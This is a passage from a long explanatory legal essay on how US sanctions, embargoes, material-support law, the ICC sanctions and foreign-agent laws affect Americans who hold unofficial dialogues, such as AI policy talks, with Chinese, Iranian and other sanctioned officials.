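A scholar who wanted a court to rule on whether the Logan Act is constitutional would probably have to risk prosecution. The plaintiffs in *Humanitarian Law Project* could sue before anyone charged them because the government had already charged about 150 people under the material-support law, which made the threat of prosecution credible. The Logan Act has led to only two indictments, the more recent in 1852, so a judge might well dismiss the scholar's suit because she had no real reason to fear prosecution.

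## May an American meet an official who is on the US sanctions list?

An American may usually talk to an official who is under US sanctions, but may not buy them dinner. Sanctions restrict money, goods and services, so it is harder to tell whether a conversation is legal when it could count as a service.

### How blocking works

Most US sanctions on individuals are imposed under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law that lets the president restrict dealings with foreigners after declaring a national emergency. The president signs an executive order describing the conduct it targets, and the Treasury or the State Department decides who fits the description. OFAC then publishes their names on its Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons List (SDN List).

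Designation freezes, or "blocks", everything the designated person owns that is in the United States or held by a US person. The owner keeps title, but nobody may move the property without OFAC's permission. US persons also may not provide funds, goods or services to the designated person, or accept any from them.

The term "US person" covers more people than can commit the Logan Act offence on their own. The definition in Congress's *Hong Kong Autonomy Act* (2020), which is typical, includes citizens, permanent residents, American organisations and "any person located in the United States". A Canadian who sends invitations from a Washington think tank is therefore a US person while she does so, and an American citizen is still a US person while in Beijing.

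The ban on services causes most of the trouble for people who organise dialogues. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *OFAC takes the position that certain kinds of SDN participation*, notes that several sets of OFAC regulations treat "services of any nature whatsoever" as property but never define a service. Their examples include transport, public relations and education. On a broad reading, an organiser who finds an official an audience is doing public relations, and a researcher who explains something is providing education.

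But IEEPA does not let the president restrict personal communication "which does not involve a transfer of anything of value". Another law firm's article, Morgan Lewis' *OFAC Signals Policy Change on Holding Conferences with Sanctioned Speakers* (2024), describes a second exemption, for "informational materials", which Congress added in 1988 and widened in 1994. An American may therefore ask a designated official what China wants from an AI agreement and hand over a published paper on the subject. OFAC's regulations generally limit the second exemption to material that already exists, so it would not cover a new paper written at the official's request.

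An organiser who pays the official a speaking fee, or pays for the official's flight, hotel room or dinner, has provided something of value. The ban also applies in the other direction, so an American should not let the official pay for her dinner. Both rules apply even when the intentions are good. Stony Brook University's guide for its researchers, *Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) Regulations*, warns that an academic purpose does not by itself exempt an activity, and mentions reimbursements and travel among the things to check.

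### What a mistake can cost

The maximum civil penalty under IEEPA is $377,700 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. OFAC set the dollar amount in *Inflation Adjustment of Civil Monetary Penalties* (2025). That amount would normally have risen in 2026, but a government shutdown prevented officials from producing the inflation figure for October 2025. In *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, White House budget director Vought (2026) told agencies to keep the 2025 amounts.

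Civil liability, unlike a Logan Act charge, does not require intent. OFAC can penalise an organiser who did not know that a guest was on the list.

The penalty for a small mistake would be far below the maximum. OFAC's enforcement guidelines base the starting penalty on the size of the transaction, and they let OFAC send a warning letter instead of imposing a penalty. For an honest mistake over a $60 dinner, the starting figure would be $1,000, or $30 if the organiser reported it voluntarily. Wilful violations are crimes, with a maximum of 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. Since 2024 the government has had ten years to bring a case under IEEPA, twice as long as it has under the Logan Act.

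### Five speakers in Beirut

Until recently, OFAC thought that merely inviting a designated person to speak could be illegal. It changed its position because of a lawsuit by the Foundation for Global Political Exchange, an American non-profit that runs small discussion meetings in the Middle East and North Africa. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, represented the Foundation. In *The Foundation for Global Political Exchange v. Department of the Treasury*, the Institute describes meetings where journalists, human rights advocates and government officials question thirty to forty leading figures from one country's politics.

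In April 2022 the Foundation applied to OFAC for a licence to include five speakers at its next meeting in Beirut. Three were on the sanctions list: Usama Hamdan, a Hamas official; Gebran Bassil, a former Lebanese foreign minister; and Jamil Sayyed, a member of Lebanon's parliament. The other two, Ammar Moussawi and Ali Fayyad, were not on the list but were associated with Hezbollah, which was. The Foundation did not plan to pay any of them or cover their expenses.

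OFAC took more than seven months to answer. Its letter of refusal, *Case No. MUL-2022-904838-1*, notes that the Foundation had postponed the conference to 4–10 December 2022. The refusal came on 6 December. (The Knight Institute writes of a meeting in January 2023, so the Foundation had presumably moved the date again.)

OFAC's reason was that "the provision of a platform" for the speakers was a service, as quoted by the magazine Reason. Hogan Lovells describes this as OFAC's long-standing view. Under that view, the guests supplied a service to the Americans by speaking, and depending on the event, the Americans might also be supplying one to the guests. An American could therefore need a government licence to listen to a sanctioned person speak.

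The Foundation sued in December 2023, arguing that OFAC had exceeded its powers under the sanctions laws and violated the First Amendment. OFAC revoked the refusal in a letter dated 8 November 2024, before a judge had ruled on either argument. It said that including the speakers was "not a service prohibited by U.S. sanctions", so the Foundation did not need a licence. The same was true of "actions ordinarily incident to facilitating their participation as speakers". The two sides settled four days later.

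The letter relied on four facts about the Foundation's plans:

- The Foundation would not engage in any financial transaction with the sanctioned speakers or for their benefit, directly or indirectly.
- It would not give them transport, lodging, goods, a fee or anything else of value.
- It organised its meetings on its own initiative and was not acting for any sanctioned person.
- It would not give the speakers specialised training or assistance, and the speakers would neither give such help to the other participants nor receive it from them.

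OFAC said that the Foundation could hold its other meetings on the same terms, in person or online. It also warned that sanctioned people had used conferences to recruit and to gather intelligence on attendees. Hogan Lovells lists this among the factors that could decide whether a future event is lawful, and says it may be hard to satisfy. That would be an odd condition, since an organiser controls what she gives a guest but can't know everything the guest is doing. Morgan Lewis treats the passage as a warning, which is the more natural reading.

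Charging the audience apparently did not matter. According to the notes on the letter, *Case No. MUL-2022-904838-1 (Revised)* (2024), in the sanctions research database TURBOFAC, the Foundation charged participants a substantial fee. OFAC may not have considered this point, so an organiser who plans to sell tickets should raise it with OFAC.

### Closed meetings and expert advice

A closed session at which a designated official gives his views and answers questions is probably lawful on the same terms as the Foundation's events. Hogan Lovells describes the letter as being about "public conferences", but the letter itself describes small-group conferences with direct engagement, which resemble a Track 2 dialogue more than a public lecture. None of the four facts depends on having an audience or reporters in the room.

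A dozen people drafting recommendations together is less like the Beirut situation, because the designated official is a collaborator as well as a speaker, and the others may be helping him with his work. Morgan Lewis also thinks it is unclear whether an organiser may include a sanctioned speaker in networking events or take extra steps to promote the speaker's appearance.

The biggest gap concerns training and advice. Suppose that the ministry official whom the AI researcher met in Beijing had been a designated person. Her explanation of how to test an AI model, the safest of her three remarks under the Logan Act, would carry more risk under sanctions law than her plea for China to accept the American proposal on incident reports. A detailed lesson in testing looks like specialised training, while the plea is only an opinion. Morgan Lewis advises Americans who deal with sanctioned people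 not to "relay or receive technical information" at all. (Explaining how to get around the chip controls would be a bad idea under either law.)

OFAC addressed the 2024 letter to one organisation, and a new administration took office ten weeks later, but that administration has repeated the position at least once. The Middle East Studies Association, a scholarly society, wanted to host an online event with Francesca Albanese, a UN human rights expert whom the State Department had sanctioned in July 2025. The association feared penalties, so the Knight Institute wrote to the Treasury on its behalf. The Treasury replied in December 2025 that hosting her speech, asking her questions and sharing research with her were "not prohibited", according to the association's *Trump Administration Concedes U.S. Researchers may Talk with Francesca Albanese* (2025). The US removed Albanese from the list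 in May 2026 after a court ruling, according to the Washington Examiner's *US removes sanctions on UN official Francesca Albanese over Israel criticism* (2026), but the reply is still useful evidence of how OFAC sees such events. It is especially helpful to scholars because it mentions sharing research, while the Beirut letter was about speakers.

TURBOFAC's notes on the Albanese reply, *Case No. ICC-EO14203-2025-1429692-1*, compare it with two earlier letters. In the first, OFAC relied on the exemptions for informational materials and travel, which left it unclear whether hosting a speaker would be prohibited without them. In the Beirut letter, OFAC mentioned exemptions but concluded that hosting the speakers was not a prohibited service. That conclusion is better for organisers because IEEPA's exemptions do not apply under some sanctions programmes, including the one that covered Hamdan.

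The Treasury was less generous in 2026 to Josh Paul, a former State Department official whom lawyers in a Canadian case had asked to testify as an expert witness. One of the parties they represented was a sanctioned Palestinian human rights group. The Knight Institute asked the Treasury to announce that such testimony needs no permission, but the Treasury instead gave Paul a specific licence with conditions and a time limit. In *A License to Speak Is a Victory but Durable Protections Are Needed*, the Knight Institute infers that the Treasury believes it has the power to forbid such testimony.

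OFAC appears to require no licence for an American to exchange views with a designated person, but it might require one for expert work that helps a designated party. Debating AI policy with a designated official is an exchange of views, while agreeing to write the official a briefing on how to regulate AI models is much closer to expert work, even if it is unpaid.

### When a designated person runs a government office

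Sanctions on an official do not automatically apply to the official's ministry. In August 2020 the United States sanctioned Carrie Lam, then Hong Kong's chief executive, and other senior officials there. OFAC (2020) explained in FAQ 840 that this did not block the Hong Kong government or any agency that a sanctioned official ran. Americans could carry on a "routine interaction" with such an agency as long as it did not involve the sanctioned official, directly or indirectly. They could also sign a contract with the government if an official who was not on the list had the authority to sign for it.

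FAQ 840 also warns Americans about contracts that a designated official signs, transactions processed on that official's behalf, and "entering into negotiations with an SDN". It does not define negotiations. Taken alone, the phrase could cover much of what happens at a Track 2 dialogue.

The ban on dealings with sanctioned officials probably doesn't cover political talks. OFAC's FAQ 840 lists negotiations as an example of "transactions or dealings" with a designated person, between signing contracts and processing transactions, so the word most naturally means bargaining over a deal. The law firm Winston & Strawn's *US Expands Sanctions Against Hong Kong Officials Including Chief Executive Carrie Lam* had read the August sanctions in much the same way, as a problem for companies if a listed official was the signatory or "primary interlocutor" to a contract. FAQ 840 also allows for "an applicable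 exemption", and personal communication is one. Four years later, OFAC's letter about Beirut accepted that political dialogue with designated people was not in itself a service.

An American who presses a designated official to change China's position on AI incidents is probably not negotiating in OFAC's sense, although a Logan Act prosecutor might well call it negotiating. Settling the budget for next year's dialogue or the terms of a joint research project with the official would be different, because those are deals. The American should make such deals with a colleague of the official's who is not on the sanctions list.

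The phrase "routine interaction" raises a similar worry, because a visit by foreign AI experts is not routine for most agencies. TURBOFAC's commentary on FAQ 840 argues that OFAC did not mean to forbid all interactions that aren't routine. It cites the passage on contracts, since a new government contract may not be routine either. It also notes that OFAC has given substantially similar guidance about officials in Burma and Venezuela.

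OFAC may revise or withdraw FAQ 840. The emergency behind the Hong Kong sanctions lapsed in July 2026, and OFAC announced in *Hong Kong-Related Sanctions Program Changes* (2026) that it was reviewing the related FAQs. The principle that blocking an official does not block the official's ministry is likely to survive the review because several sanctions programmes share it.

### Which Chinese officials are on the list?

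Until July 2026, the United States had 48 officials from Hong Kong and Beijing on the SDN List over the suppression of Hong Kong's autonomy. The president has to renew a national emergency every year, and Donald Trump let the one concerning Hong Kong expire on 14 July. Three days later, OFAC's *Hong Kong-related Designations Updates and Removals* (2026) removed nine officials, including Hong Kong's secretary for justice, Paul Lam, because their designations had depended on the emergency alone. Americans may now deal with these nine as they would with anyone else.

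The other 39 are also subject to the Hong Kong Autonomy Act, which does not need an emergency to stay in force. OFAC moved them from the SDN List to its Non-SDN Menu-Based Sanctions List, but it is still not safe to take them to dinner. OFAC's entry for each of them says that their property is blocked and that "all transactions with this individual are prohibited, except for the importation of goods". The law firm Baker McKenzie describes the list as one of people under "non-blocking" sanctions, which could easily mislead a reader about these 39.

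An organiser who searches only the SDN List will therefore miss them. Nine Democratic members of Congress complained in a letter to Trump, published by the Office of Rep. McGovern (2026), that companies' screening systems often don't check the menu-based list. OFAC's online search tool covers both lists.

The exemption for personal communication is part of IEEPA. It probably also applies under the new legal basis, the Hong Kong Autonomy Act, because that act borrows the president's powers under IEEPA and probably the limits on those powers too. If it doesn't apply, an American could still rely on OFAC's reasoning in the Beirut letter that hosting a speaker is not a prohibited service.

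Most of the 39 work, or used to work, on policing, national security or Hong Kong's relations with Beijing, and would have no reason to attend an AI dialogue. One exception is Tan Tieniu, a computer scientist known for his research on computer vision and pattern recognition. The United States designated him because he was a deputy director of Beijing's Liaison Office in Hong Kong, and he later became the Communist Party secretary of Nanjing University. Someone listing senior Chinese AI scientists might well include him without thinking about Hong Kong.

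The 39 include other scientists. Chen Zhu, a leukaemia specialist and former health minister, is on the list because he was a vice-chair of the standing committee of China's national legislature. If Hong Kong's current chief executive, John Lee, opened an AI conference in the city, an American in the audience would have nothing to worry about, but an American co-host should make sure she is not paying for his lunch.

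The United States has also sanctioned Chinese officials for reasons other than Hong Kong. From 2020 it used its Global Magnitsky programme, which targets human rights abuse and corruption worldwide, against officials responsible for Xinjiang, including Chen Quanguo, then the region's party secretary. In 2018 it sanctioned General Li Shangfu over purchases of Russian weapons. Li became defence minister in 2023, and China refused to let him hold formal talks with the American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, while he was under sanctions. American officials replied that the sanctions did not prevent the two men from meeting on official business. OFAC has general licences for the US government's own work under many programmes, but a private delegation meeting a designated minister cannot use them.

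The officials whom Americans are most likely to meet at an AI dialogue come from the foreign ministry, the science and technology ministry or the internet regulator. None of these bodies is blocked, and no sanctions programme targets Chinese officials for working on AI. An organiser still has to check every name, and check again shortly before the meeting, because the list may change with relations between the two countries. According to the letter from McGovern and his colleagues, China's commerce ministry said that the lapse of the Hong Kong emergency carried out an understanding reached in trade talks. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported that American officials called it an administrative effort to streamline procedures. The letter notes that the State Department could restore sanctions on the nine by updating a report to Congress.

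### Lists that do not block anyone

People often describe a Chinese university or company as "sanctioned" when it is on a list that has nothing to do with blocking.

| List | Kept by | Main effect | Effect on a meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDN List | OFAC | Blocks property and bans funds, goods and services | Conversation is usually lawful, but hospitality and payments are not |
| Menu-Based Sanctions List | OFAC | Varies by entry; blocks the 39 officials listed over Hong Kong | Same as the SDN List for those 39 |
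| Entity List | Commerce Department | Requires a licence to export goods, software or technology to those listed | Meeting and hospitality are lawful, but sharing technology may need a licence |
| Chinese military companies | Pentagon | Restricts the Pentagon's own contracts | None |

The Entity List matters most for AI dialogues because it includes Chinese universities and research institutes. George Mason University warns its staff about several of them, including institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the University of Science and Technology of China. Anyone who shares technology covered by the export regulations with these institutions needs a licence, even if the same technology could go to other recipients in China without one. The government will normally refuse to grant it. An American may still invite a professor from a listed university to a workshop and pay for the flight,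 but export controls govern what they may discuss there.

Congress requires the Pentagon to publish a list of Chinese military companies that operate in the United States. In January 2025 the Pentagon added Tencent, which develops AI models and runs China's most popular messaging app. Tencent objected, since a listing can scare off investors and business partners. But a listing does not freeze a company's property or stop Americans from meeting its researchers. A think tank that does work for the Pentagon should still read its contract, which may restrict more than the list does.

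Some Chinese technology companies are blocked. OFAC designated Integrity Technology Group, a Beijing cybersecurity company, in January 2025 over hacking of American targets. Blocking also covers any organisation if people on the SDN List together own at least half of it, even if OFAC has never named it. According to McGovern and his colleagues, this "50 Percent Rule" no longer applies to the 39 officials on the menu-based list. An organiser inviting a guest from a private company may therefore need to look up the company's owners as well as the guest.

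### Americans on China's lists

China also sanctions individual Americans, and its sanctions affect unofficial dialogues more directly than US sanctions do, because they have targeted former officials, researchers and think tanks.

On the day Joe Biden became president in January 2021, China announced sanctions on 28 people from the outgoing administration. They included Mike Pompeo, the secretary of state, and Matthew Pottinger, the deputy national security adviser. China barred them and their families from the mainland, Hong Kong and Macau, and restricted companies and institutions associated with them from doing business with China. A think tank that hires one of them therefore has to consider its own access to China as well as that person's.

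That June, China passed its Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. It lets the government refuse visas, freeze property in China, and bar people and organisations there from transactions, cooperation "or other activities" with those it lists. The word "cooperation" makes this potentially broader than American blocking, since two scholars can cooperate without either giving the other anything of value. In December 2023, China used the law against Kharon, an American company that researches supply chains in Xinjiang, and against two researchers.

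In April 2023, China sanctioned the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington, and the Reagan Library in California after they hosted Taiwan's president, Tsai Ing-wen. It restricted Chinese universities and other institutions from exchanges and cooperation with either one. An American organiser who invites a Hudson scholar could therefore lose the Chinese participants, even if the meeting is in Singapore and everybody pays their own way.

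China, like the United States, allows official business despite its sanctions. It sanctioned Marco Rubio in 2020, when he was a senator, but its foreign minister, Wang Yi, met him in Malaysia in July 2025, when Rubio was secretary of state. A scholar on China's sanctions list holds no office that would oblige Beijing to see her, so an organiser should ask the Chinese co-host about every American name before sending the invitations.

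## What changes when the other side is an embargoed state, a terrorist group or a sanctioned court?

Checking every guest against the sanctions lists is enough for most meetings with Chinese participants, but not for a meeting with Iranians, because an embargo restricts goods and services to a whole country. An American organiser can need a licence to provide a service to a mathematician from Tehran who isn't on any list.

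### The embargo on Iran

The law firm King & Spalding's guide *U.S. Sanctions Escalation Targets Third Countries Supporting Iran Trade* (2026) describes a ban on nearly all transactions between US persons and Iran. The ban on services generally covers people who ordinarily live in Iran, even while they are abroad. The United States also blocks the entire Iranian government, so US persons may not provide hospitality or payments to a foreign ministry official from Tehran, even if OFAC has never named that official. In Hong Kong, by contrast, sanctions on senior officials did not extend to their departments.

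OFAC used to make an exception to its Iran sanctions for some conferences. FindLaw's *Importation and exportation of services related to conferences in the United States* reproduces the general licence, 31 CFR § 560.554. The licence let people living in Iran take part in public conferences in the United States, and let Americans provide services for that purpose. Americans could also sponsor a public conference that Iranians attended in a third country, as long as it was not "tailored in whole or in part" to Iran or its residents. The licence did not cover the Iranian government, other blocked persons, or any release of technology or software to someone living in Iran.

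A typical US–Iran Track 2 dialogue would have failed these conditions because it is private, is designed for Iranians and often includes someone from the government. The licence was more useful for events like a large scientific congress in Istanbul, but OFAC read it narrowly. According to TURBOFAC's notes on the case, someone asked in 2017 about presenting at a third-country conference where Iran's ambassador was due to speak, and OFAC decided that permission to sponsor a conference did not extend to presenting at one.

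On 24 August 2026 OFAC indefinitely suspended the conference licence and four others, including one for academic exchanges. OFAC's *Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations* (2026) lists reasons including Iran's attacks on American allies, its rebuilding of its weapons programmes and its attempts to make money from the Strait of Hormuz. The American and Iranian presidents had signed a memorandum in June to ease economic pressure and stop the fighting, but it had broken down. Organisers had until 8 September to wind up any activities the licences had allowed. On that day OFAC's *Suspension of Certain Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations General Licenses* (2026) announced further suspensions and did not restore the conference licence.

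Unofficial diplomacy is attractive partly because it can continue when official talks collapse, but that is also when a government is most likely to tighten an embargo.

### What can an organiser of US–Iran talks still do?

The suspension removed a permission but did not change IEEPA, which still exempts personal communication, published material and ordinary travel. An American may therefore fly to Vienna at her own expense, talk to an Iranian professor about nuclear inspections and give him a published article.

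It is harder to tell whether sanctions allow someone to organise the meeting. TURBOFAC (2014) notes in its commentary on a similar licence that sanctions prohibit conference activities only if they are "services", a concept it calls increasingly vague. OFAC's 2024 letter about the Beirut meetings suggests that hosting a speaker is not a prohibited service. But the letter concerned a few people with ties to sanctioned groups, not an embargoed country, so an organiser of US–Iran talks should not treat it as a licence.

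The safest arrangement is probably for a European institute to choose the guests, hire the room and pay the bills, while the Americans attend as ordinary participants. An American foundation can't simply give the institute the money, because the Iran rules also forbid US persons to finance or facilitate a foreigner's transaction that they could not carry out themselves. It is unclear whether an American needs a licence to chair the sessions or draft the joint paper, but an American who trains the Iranians or pays for their hotel does need one.

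Sanctions programmes commonly allow work that federal employees, contractors and grantees do for the US government. An organiser with a State Department grant for the dialogue could ask OFAC whether the Iran rules allow it on that basis. Encouragement from a diplomat would not make the meeting government business, even if it counted as permission under the Logan Act. A government contract would also make it harder for both sides to deny official involvement.

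Otherwise, a private organiser can apply for a specific licence. The University of California's *OFAC Suspends Key Iran-Related Authorizations Affecting Academic Activities* (2026) tells staff to expect a wait of three to twelve months or longer, with no guarantee of approval, and to stop any activity that needs a licence until they have one. A decision on a dialogue meant to calm a crisis could easily come after the crisis is over. OFAC suspended the general licences to match a harder foreign policy, so an applicant whose dialogue lacks State Department support probably has a poor chance of approval.

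### Advising a listed terrorist group

Some Iranian guests would raise a more serious problem because the secretary of state has listed the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a powerful branch of Iran's armed forces, as a foreign terrorist organisation. The criminal ban on material support, 18 U.S.C. § 2339B, therefore applies to the Corps, along with the embargo. The ban also covers groups that mediators often have to deal with, such as Hamas and Hezbollah.

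The crime under section 2339B differs from a sanctions violation mainly in what the defendant must have known. Criminal sanctions cases, unlike civil ones, require proof of wilfulness, which generally means the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful. Section 2339B requires only that the defendant knowingly helped the group and knew either that it was on the list or that it engaged in terrorism. A mediator who sincerely believed her advice was legal would have a defence to the sanctions crime but not to a charge under section 2339B.

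Either crime carries up to 20 years in prison, and § 2339B allows a life sentence if someone dies as a result. King & Spalding notes that supporting the Guards can also bring civil liability. After the Supreme Court's decision in *Humanitarian Law Project*, a mediator cannot rely on her good intentions as a defense.

A mediator may still meet the group. Under that decision, she crosses the line when she passes on a specific skill or advice based on specialised knowledge. Suppose she is trying to arrange a ceasefire:

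- She may ask the group's negotiator what it would accept, and say that she thinks its latest demand is hopeless.
- She may not train its negotiators or advise them on how to petition the United Nations, even though this might help end the fighting.
- Carrying the group's proposals to the other side at its request is risky, because a prosecutor could call it a service done under the group's direction.

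Much of a mediator's ordinary work is therefore legally risky. Besides passing messages, a good mediator often explains how other ceasefires dealt with prisoners or inspections. A general remark about this is probably lawful, but a detailed briefing for the group's lawyers probably isn't.

The statute lets the secretary of state, with the attorney general's agreement, approve training, expert advice or the provision of personnel, unless the support may be used for terrorism. This approval is separate from an OFAC licence, so a mediator may need both.

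### Americans who advised the International Criminal Court

The United States is not a member of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague, which tries people for war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity. On 6 February 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14203, which objected to the court's attempts to prosecute Americans and Israelis and imposed sanctions on its chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. The order also prohibited "services" by, to or for the benefit of anyone designated under it, so Americans who had given Khan's office legal advice for years risked prison if they continued.

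Two of them sued in Maine. *Smith v. Trump*, a case page from the American Civil Liberties Union, which represents them, describes the work they had stopped. Matthew Smith, who co-founded a human rights group, had given the prosecutor's office evidence of genocide against the Rohingya people of Myanmar. Akila Radhakrishnan, a lawyer, had advised the office on investigating sexual violence against Afghan women under the Taliban.

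The law professors Gabor Rona and Lisa Davis sued in New York. Davis had advised the prosecutor on crimes of gender persecution and trained his investigators. After the order, she stopped doing both, withdrew a publication and cancelled a podcast appearance. Rona gave up plans to write blog posts and to file briefs supporting the prosecutor, and stopped expressing some of his opinions about the court in his classes.

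Both pairs won in July 2025. In Maine, Judge Nancy Torresen issued a preliminary injunction, an order that protects the plaintiffs while their case continues. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Smith v. Trump*, she found that the ban probably failed even the easier of the two free-speech tests because the government had not explained how advice about atrocities in Myanmar or Afghanistan threatened American interests.

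Twelve days later, in *Rona v. Trump*, Judge Furman (2025) went further and granted Rona and Davis a permanent injunction. He applied strict scrutiny because the order restricted their speech only if it benefited Khan. The government wanted to deter the International Criminal Court from prosecuting Americans and their allies. But the order also seemed to ban help with cases the United States had supported, such as those in Ukraine and Sudan, and the judge ruled that it was far too broad.

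The government argued that the order didn't restrict protected speech, citing a statement on OFAC's website and the 2024 letter about Beirut. Furman wasn't persuaded, because the statement and the letter were older than the order and neither professor wanted to invite Khan to a conference. He added that the First Amendment "does not leave us at the mercy of noblesse oblige", quoting an earlier Supreme Court decision.

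The government also said that the exemption for informational materials covers material that circulates widely in a standard form, but not "bespoke" advice or interactive training. It conceded that the order might prohibit a legal brief written at Khan's request and in coordination with him.

A third case ended faster. Eric Iverson, an American prosecutor who led the court's investigations in Darfur, sued in May 2025. Just over a week later, the government gave him a licence to continue working.

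### The appeals, and the sanctions of October 2026

Davis surveyed the litigation in August 2026 in Just Security's *New International Criminal Court Sanctions and the Threat to U.S. Democracy* and mentioned no appeal of her own victory or the Maine injunction. The Maine case is ongoing. The court refused to dismiss it in September 2026, and the government filed its answer in October.

The appeal she did describe concerns Francesca Albanese, the UN expert whom the Middle East Studies Association wanted to host. Her husband and daughter, both American citizens, won a preliminary injunction against the sanctions on her in May 2026. The ACLU's *Plaintiffs Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2026) explains that the judge thought the daughter could sue even though OFAC had given her a limited licence, because having to depend on a licence was itself an injury. Albanese was removed from the sanctions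 list that month, but on 15 June a federal appeals court put the injunction on hold. Sekulow celebrated the decision in *DC Circuit Allows Sanctions Against Anti-Israel UN Official To Go Into Effect*, writing for a group that had supported the government. Davis reported in August that the sanctions were in force while the appeal continued.

Two of the appeals judges suggested that the family's claim might fail because Albanese is a foreigner who acted outside the United States. That reasoning is less of a threat to Rona and Davis, who were defending their own right to speak, but it could be a serious problem for three ICC judges, all foreigners, who sued in June 2026 over the sanctions on them.

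On 9 October 2026 the United States imposed sanctions on the court itself. According to *‘Piece by piece’* (Quell, 2026), the sanctions cut the court off from dollars, financial services and technology companies, and give American businesses six months to end their ties with it. Before that, an American could try to work only with court staff who were not sanctioned and argue that the work did not benefit anyone who was. That is harder now, because a service to any part of the court is likely to count as a service to a designated organisation. The six-month period may not cover new work.

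The four successful plaintiffs are in a better position. If the October sanctions rest on the same executive order, their injunctions probably still protect them. But Furman's order covers only the activities he and the complaint described, so Rona and Davis would need to be careful about taking on a different kind of work for the ICC.

The new policy could also change the constitutional argument. In August Secretary of State Marco Rubio threatened to "systematically dismantle" the court. Davis thinks this broader aim is no easier to defend than the old one, and she is right that a judge may not accept it as a compelling reason to restrict speech. But the plaintiffs won in 2025 largely because their work had little to do with the prosecutions that worried the government. If the aim is to stop the court from functioning, any help to the court works against that aim, which weakens the plaintiffs'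 argument.

### What the rulings mean for other advice

These cases help an American who wants to advise a designated person, but they do not make such advice generally lawful. Judge Furman accepted that the professors' advice fell within the ban on services. He ruled for them on First Amendment grounds, and the ruling protects only them. A judge in another district could disagree, and organisations that want the same protection have had to bring their own suits. In July 2026 two advocacy groups sued after asking OFAC whether their planned work was allowed and getting no reply.

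Furman's reasoning would be most useful where the advice has nothing to do with the reason for the sanctions. For example, the United States sanctioned the computer scientist Tan Tieniu over Hong Kong's autonomy. If an American explained to him how to test an AI model for dangerous abilities, the government would struggle to explain how this harmed Hong Kong. It would have a much stronger case against someone who advised an Iranian nuclear official on centrifuges.

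Furman also distinguished *Humanitarian Law Project*, in which the government had findings by Congress and an official's sworn statement about how aid to terrorist groups causes harm. The government offered nothing comparable in the ICC case. Furman's ruling is therefore of little help to a mediator who advises Hamas. It might be more useful to a scholar charged under the Logan Act, because she could demand similar evidence that private conversations damage American diplomacy.

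### Why China is different

The University of California lists Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russian-controlled parts of Ukraine as the places under the most comprehensive sanctions. China is not on the list, and there is no general ban on providing services to it. An American may therefore organise a closed meeting in Beijing designed entirely for Chinese experts, and pay for everyone's dinner, without a conference licence, provided that none of the guests is blocked.

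Embargo rules on conferences differ by country. The US rules on Cuba, as CustomsMobile's *Transactions related to conferences in third countries* recorded them in February 2026, let Americans organise and attend conferences with Cubans in third countries. Unlike the Iranian licence, they did not require the event to be public or forbid tailoring it to the embargoed country's nationals.

The Iran embargo can affect a meeting in China because it depends on where a guest ordinarily lives. If a Chinese university brings a visiting professor whose home is in Tehran, or lets a colleague join by video from there, the American organiser has an Iranian participant and should call a sanctions lawyer before the session.

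## When do talks make someone a foreign agent or an exporter of technology?

Sanctions problems mostly arise before a meeting, when an organiser decides whom to invite and who will pay. Foreign-agent problems usually start afterwards, when the Americans tell people in Washington what they heard. Export controls apply to the conversation itself if it becomes technical.

### The FARA test

Congress passed the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) in 1938 to expose Nazi propaganda. The law requires certain agents to register with the Justice Department within ten days and disclose whom they work for, what they do and what they receive. It doesn't forbid anyone to work for foreigners.

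The first part of the definition of an agent in the Justice Department's *FARA Index and Act* is the person's relationship with a foreign principal. A person can be an agent without being an employee or having a contract, by acting "at the order, request, or under the direction or control" of the principal. The principal can be a government or almost any person or organisation based abroad, so a Chinese university and a London think tank both count.

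The agent must also do at least one of these things inside the United States, in the principal's interests:

- engage in political activities, meaning anything she believes or intends will influence US officials or the public on US policy or a foreign government's political interests
- work as a publicity agent, public relations adviser or political consultant
- collect or hand out money or other things of value
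- represent the principal before a US agency or official

She does not have to be paid or keep the arrangement secret.

The word "request" causes the most difficulty. Read literally, it would cover a Chinese professor's remark over lunch, "Do tell people in Washington that we're serious about this." In *Attorney General v. Irish Northern Aid Committee* (1982), a federal appeals court read the word more narrowly, as something between a command and a plea. A specific request to a specific person is much more likely to count than a general appeal for support.

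FARA exempts people who engage "only" in genuine religious, academic, scientific or artistic pursuits. A joint paper with Tsinghua University on how neural networks work should qualify. But a Justice Department regulation denies the exemption to anyone who also engages in political activities for the foreign principal. Most Track 2 dialogues are meant to affect policy, so the exemption helps their participants less than its wording suggests. They can usually make a better case by arguing that they are not acting for a foreign principal at all.

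A wilful failure to register carries up to five years in prison.

### An opinion about a conference

The official advice that comes closest to covering a Track 2 dialogue concerns an American non-profit that planned to host a conference abroad with a foreign research institute. The non-profit would pay for American policymakers and journalists to attend, and work with the institute on the agenda and outcomes. In October 2024 the Justice Department's FARA Unit told the non-profit to register, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *FARA Enforcement in 2025*.

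The unit thought that the agreement between the two organisations created an agency relationship, and that paying for the Americans' travel and housing meant giving out things of value in the institute's interest. It also rejected another exemption, for activities that do not predominantly serve a foreign interest. Mayer Brown points out that the unit identified no connection to a foreign government in its opinion, although such a connection is relevant under the regulation on that exemption. The reasoning is open to challenge, but the opinion suggests that FARA can apply to people who are not lobbyists.

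In another opinion that month, the unit told two American law professors that they did not have to register as foreign agents for their work on a research study. Their contract was with an American organisation, and staff at its foreign subsidiary only helped with administration. An American organiser is therefore safer if she sets her own agenda, pays for her side with American money and decides what to tell policymakers afterwards. If she is unsure, she can ask the FARA Unit for a formal advisory opinion before she starts, according to the law firm Saul Ewing (2026).

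### Section 951

Section 951 of the federal criminal code, *Agents of foreign governments*, makes it a crime to act in the United States as an agent of a foreign government without first notifying the Attorney General. The maximum sentence is ten years, twice the maximum under FARA.

An agent here is someone who has agreed to act in the United States under the "direction or control" of a foreign government or one of its officials. The activity doesn't have to be political, so finding out where a dissident lives would be enough if the person had agreed to take instructions from a foreign official. The law exempts legal commercial transactions but has no exception for academic work.

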